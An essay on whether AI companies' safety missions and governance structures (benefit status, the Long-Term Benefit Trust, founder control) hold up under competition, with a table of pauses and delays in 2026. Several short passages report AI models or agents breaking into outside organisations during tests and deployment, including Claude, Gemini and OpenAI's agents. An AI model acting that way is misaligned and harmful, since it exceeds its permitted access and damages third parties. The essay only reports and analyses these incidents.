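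### Missions at Google, Facebook and OpenAI

Google's history suggests that foreseeing a danger does not necessarily protect a company from it. In 1998 its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Two years later Google was selling advertisements, and in 2024 they brought in about three quarters of its parent company's revenue. The founders tried to limit the bias by labelling advertisements and keeping them apart from ordinary results. But the labels became less conspicuous over the years, and in January 2020 Google made advertisements and results look so alike that users complained and it partly reversed the change.

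DeepMind's founders also worried about AI before they sold their company to Google in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had turned them down.

When Facebook prepared to sell shares in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it "was not originally created to be a company" but to make the world more open and connected. This mission gave reformers little help because it did not include preventing harm, and more users and more sharing advanced both the mission and revenue. An Anthropic employee can at least quote the company's mission when arguing against a release.

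Zuckerberg also holds most of the votes, so investors couldn't force him to drop a costly safeguard, but he often rejected such safeguards himself. Such control also lets a founder overrule investors who want more safeguards. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

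OpenAI resembles Anthropic more closely. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had some authority over the change, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge.

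OpenAI removed the profit caps that October, when its for-profit company became a public benefit corporation. A foundation now holds about a quarter of the shares and can appoint and remove directors, who must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The founders' motive hadn't been enough to preserve their original structure, and much of what survived did so because public officials had power over a charity's assets.

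### What benefit status and the trust can compel

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They can therefore give up profit for safety with little fear of a lawsuit, but this duty requires very little of them. Delaware law protects an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, as long as some sensible person would have approved it.

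Someone harmed by a model can't sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. Shareholders can, if together they own at least 2 percent of a listed company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price on 30 November, $2 million was about 18,800 shares, so a few well-paid employees could bring a case, though they would probably lose. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI started with that status in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped it by May 2024, CNBC later reported.

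The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power, because it can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive or order a pause itself, so trustees who wanted either would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

On most other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They decide by majority how to vote it, so four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined. By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. Employees therefore have a formal say that staff at Exxon or Philip Morris never had. However, when OpenAI's staff used their informal power in 2023, they did so to bring back a chief executive rather than to slow anything down.

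This structure addresses the main cause of BP's retreat, since investors can't use their votes to force a new strategy on Anthropic's founders. But Anthropic has committed to spending more than $800 billion on computing power and will need to raise more money, which investors can still decline to provide.

### Leading by example

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry. It can publish safety methods for rivals to adopt. Its responsible practices can attract the best recruits, which pushes rivals to match those practices, and its reports on danger can help the public oversee every company. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

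He admits that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field by leading. He still rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

thezvi replies that rivals copy the speed along with the good practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. He also finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe AI was impossible and then stop. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at once. It also doubts that anyone could verify an international speed limit, because a satellite can count missiles but can't tell whether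 a data centre is training its own successor or answering questions about recipes.

The most useful reply may be in Amodei's own footnote, where he says the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If a company three months behind the leader kept most of its influence, it could set nearly as good an example while putting less pressure on everyone else, but nobody has measured how much influence it would lose.

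The best evidence for Amodei's view is that OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did, even though their access exposes a company's secrets and mistakes. Neither company has given evaluators everything it promised.

### The duty to stay ahead

Zarkesh describes how this reasoning can go wrong among sincere people. If they think their company is safer than its rivals, keeping it ahead starts to look like a moral duty.

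Suppose people at an AI company believe the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a rival leads and 5 percent if their company does. If they would otherwise fall behind, a shortcut that raises their own risk to 8 percent seems justified, and so does a second that raises it to 9 percent. But if the risk with the rival leading was actually 6 percent, the two shortcuts made catastrophe more likely than letting the rival win would have.

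The company therefore has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because a kinder view of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's strategy shows the effect. Its leaders were at first unsure whether to work on models' abilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites Anthropic's decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement in which it keeps no record of a customer's exchanges with its models. The company reversed that decision under competitive pressure.

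Anthropic may still be right about its rivals, and if it is safer than they are, its lead does reduce the risk. But its employees are badly placed to judge, since the answer determines whether their work has been good or harmful. Zarkesh says he didn't realise how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. An outside body that compared developers' safety practices would have less reason to favour one of them.

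In November OpenAI gave Anthropic a reason to trust it a little more by publishing figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. It suggested that the industry use such figures to pace development. Zarkesh calls the publication an "olive branch" because companies guard these numbers closely, but he adds that OpenAI may expect such a measure to favor it.

### Nathan Calvin's list

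Calvin judged Anthropic by its conduct. In October he listed nine actions from the previous year:

- Growth: a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, a reported 26 percent of AI development tasks that Claude "leads", and heavy internal spending on faster AI research.
- Safety policies: the end of its promise to pause, and a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law.
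- Dealings with government: the draft federal bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a misconfigured test and not on misaligned goals.

He concluded that Anthropic was "primarily trying to win the race to super intelligence" and that safety came second (Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

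Amodei answered that the growth was ordinary business and predated his call for slower progress. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post, similarly argues that a rigid promise can bind a company to something that turns out not to help safety. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have dealt with government better.

His own list included the strict biology filters, the dispute with the Pentagon, support for limits on chip exports to China, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic also had its Mythos models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

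Many of these actions fit either man's view. A company would buy a lot of computing power whether it was trying to win or to lead by example. Export limits anger Anthropic's suppliers, but they also hold back its Chinese rivals. Cases where caution helped American competitors, such as the biology filters, are more telling. So is the delay with Mythos, unless Anthropic had another reason for it, such as a shortage of chips to run Mythos. thezvi suspects that other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several of the cases Amodei cites.

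### Pauses and delays in 2026

In 2026, both leading AI developers did something like holding back their main products while staff studied the danger, which Philip Morris and Exxon did not do.

| Step | Immediate cost | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A planned release | Its researchers' concerns |
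| Anthropic, then OpenAI, promises access for evaluators, September | Some secrecy | Anthropic cites faster progress and the attack |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run, November | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers voiced safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But by late November it had released a successor, Astra 6.2, as thezvi mentions in *AI #196*.

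METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The finding was awkward for Anthropic because Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September.

Anthropic postponed the start of its next training run from November to January. Before then, it planned to improve its models' alignment and move sensitive work to restricted computing clusters, and it said it had already fixed more than 18,000 security issues (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" (Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But it had given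 customers a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, earlier in November (thezvi, in *AI #194*).

Six weeks is a modest sacrifice given how fast Anthropic works. A company that works twice as fast as last year but loses six full weeks still makes about 77 percent more progress than last year. Anthropic lost less than that, because it postponed one training run and continued its other research.

Shareholders didn't lose money at first, either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. If Amodei still held the shares listed in the prospectus, his paper gain was about $3.6 billion, although the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. Other news may have moved the price, and the delay could still cost shareholders money if a rival releases its next model first.

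### Reformers, incidents or public pressure

Amodei gives most of the credit to events. In September he named two things that had changed his mind: the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He said no incident had prompted the November delay. But chief executives have little reason to say that their staff or critics pushed them. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September essay, which followed Coxon's resignation, as marketing for the share offering.

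Incidents probably explain the timing best, especially at OpenAI, which paused training within weeks of learning what its agents had done. They don't explain why companies respond differently. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July that its models had broken into three organisations. That difference fits the mission objection, but Meta, an advertising company, disclosed a similar break-in in August.

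Two smaller decisions give clearer evidence for reformers. Researchers' concerns reportedly led OpenAI to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were about to release new models. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report.

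In that case staff raised a specific danger before a release, and the chief executive delayed it at an inconvenient time. But a week is a short delay, and the test results were what he wanted. Amodei has said he will extend the current delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. His willingness to delay would be tested more if the safety staff were still objecting by then and a rival had just released a better model.
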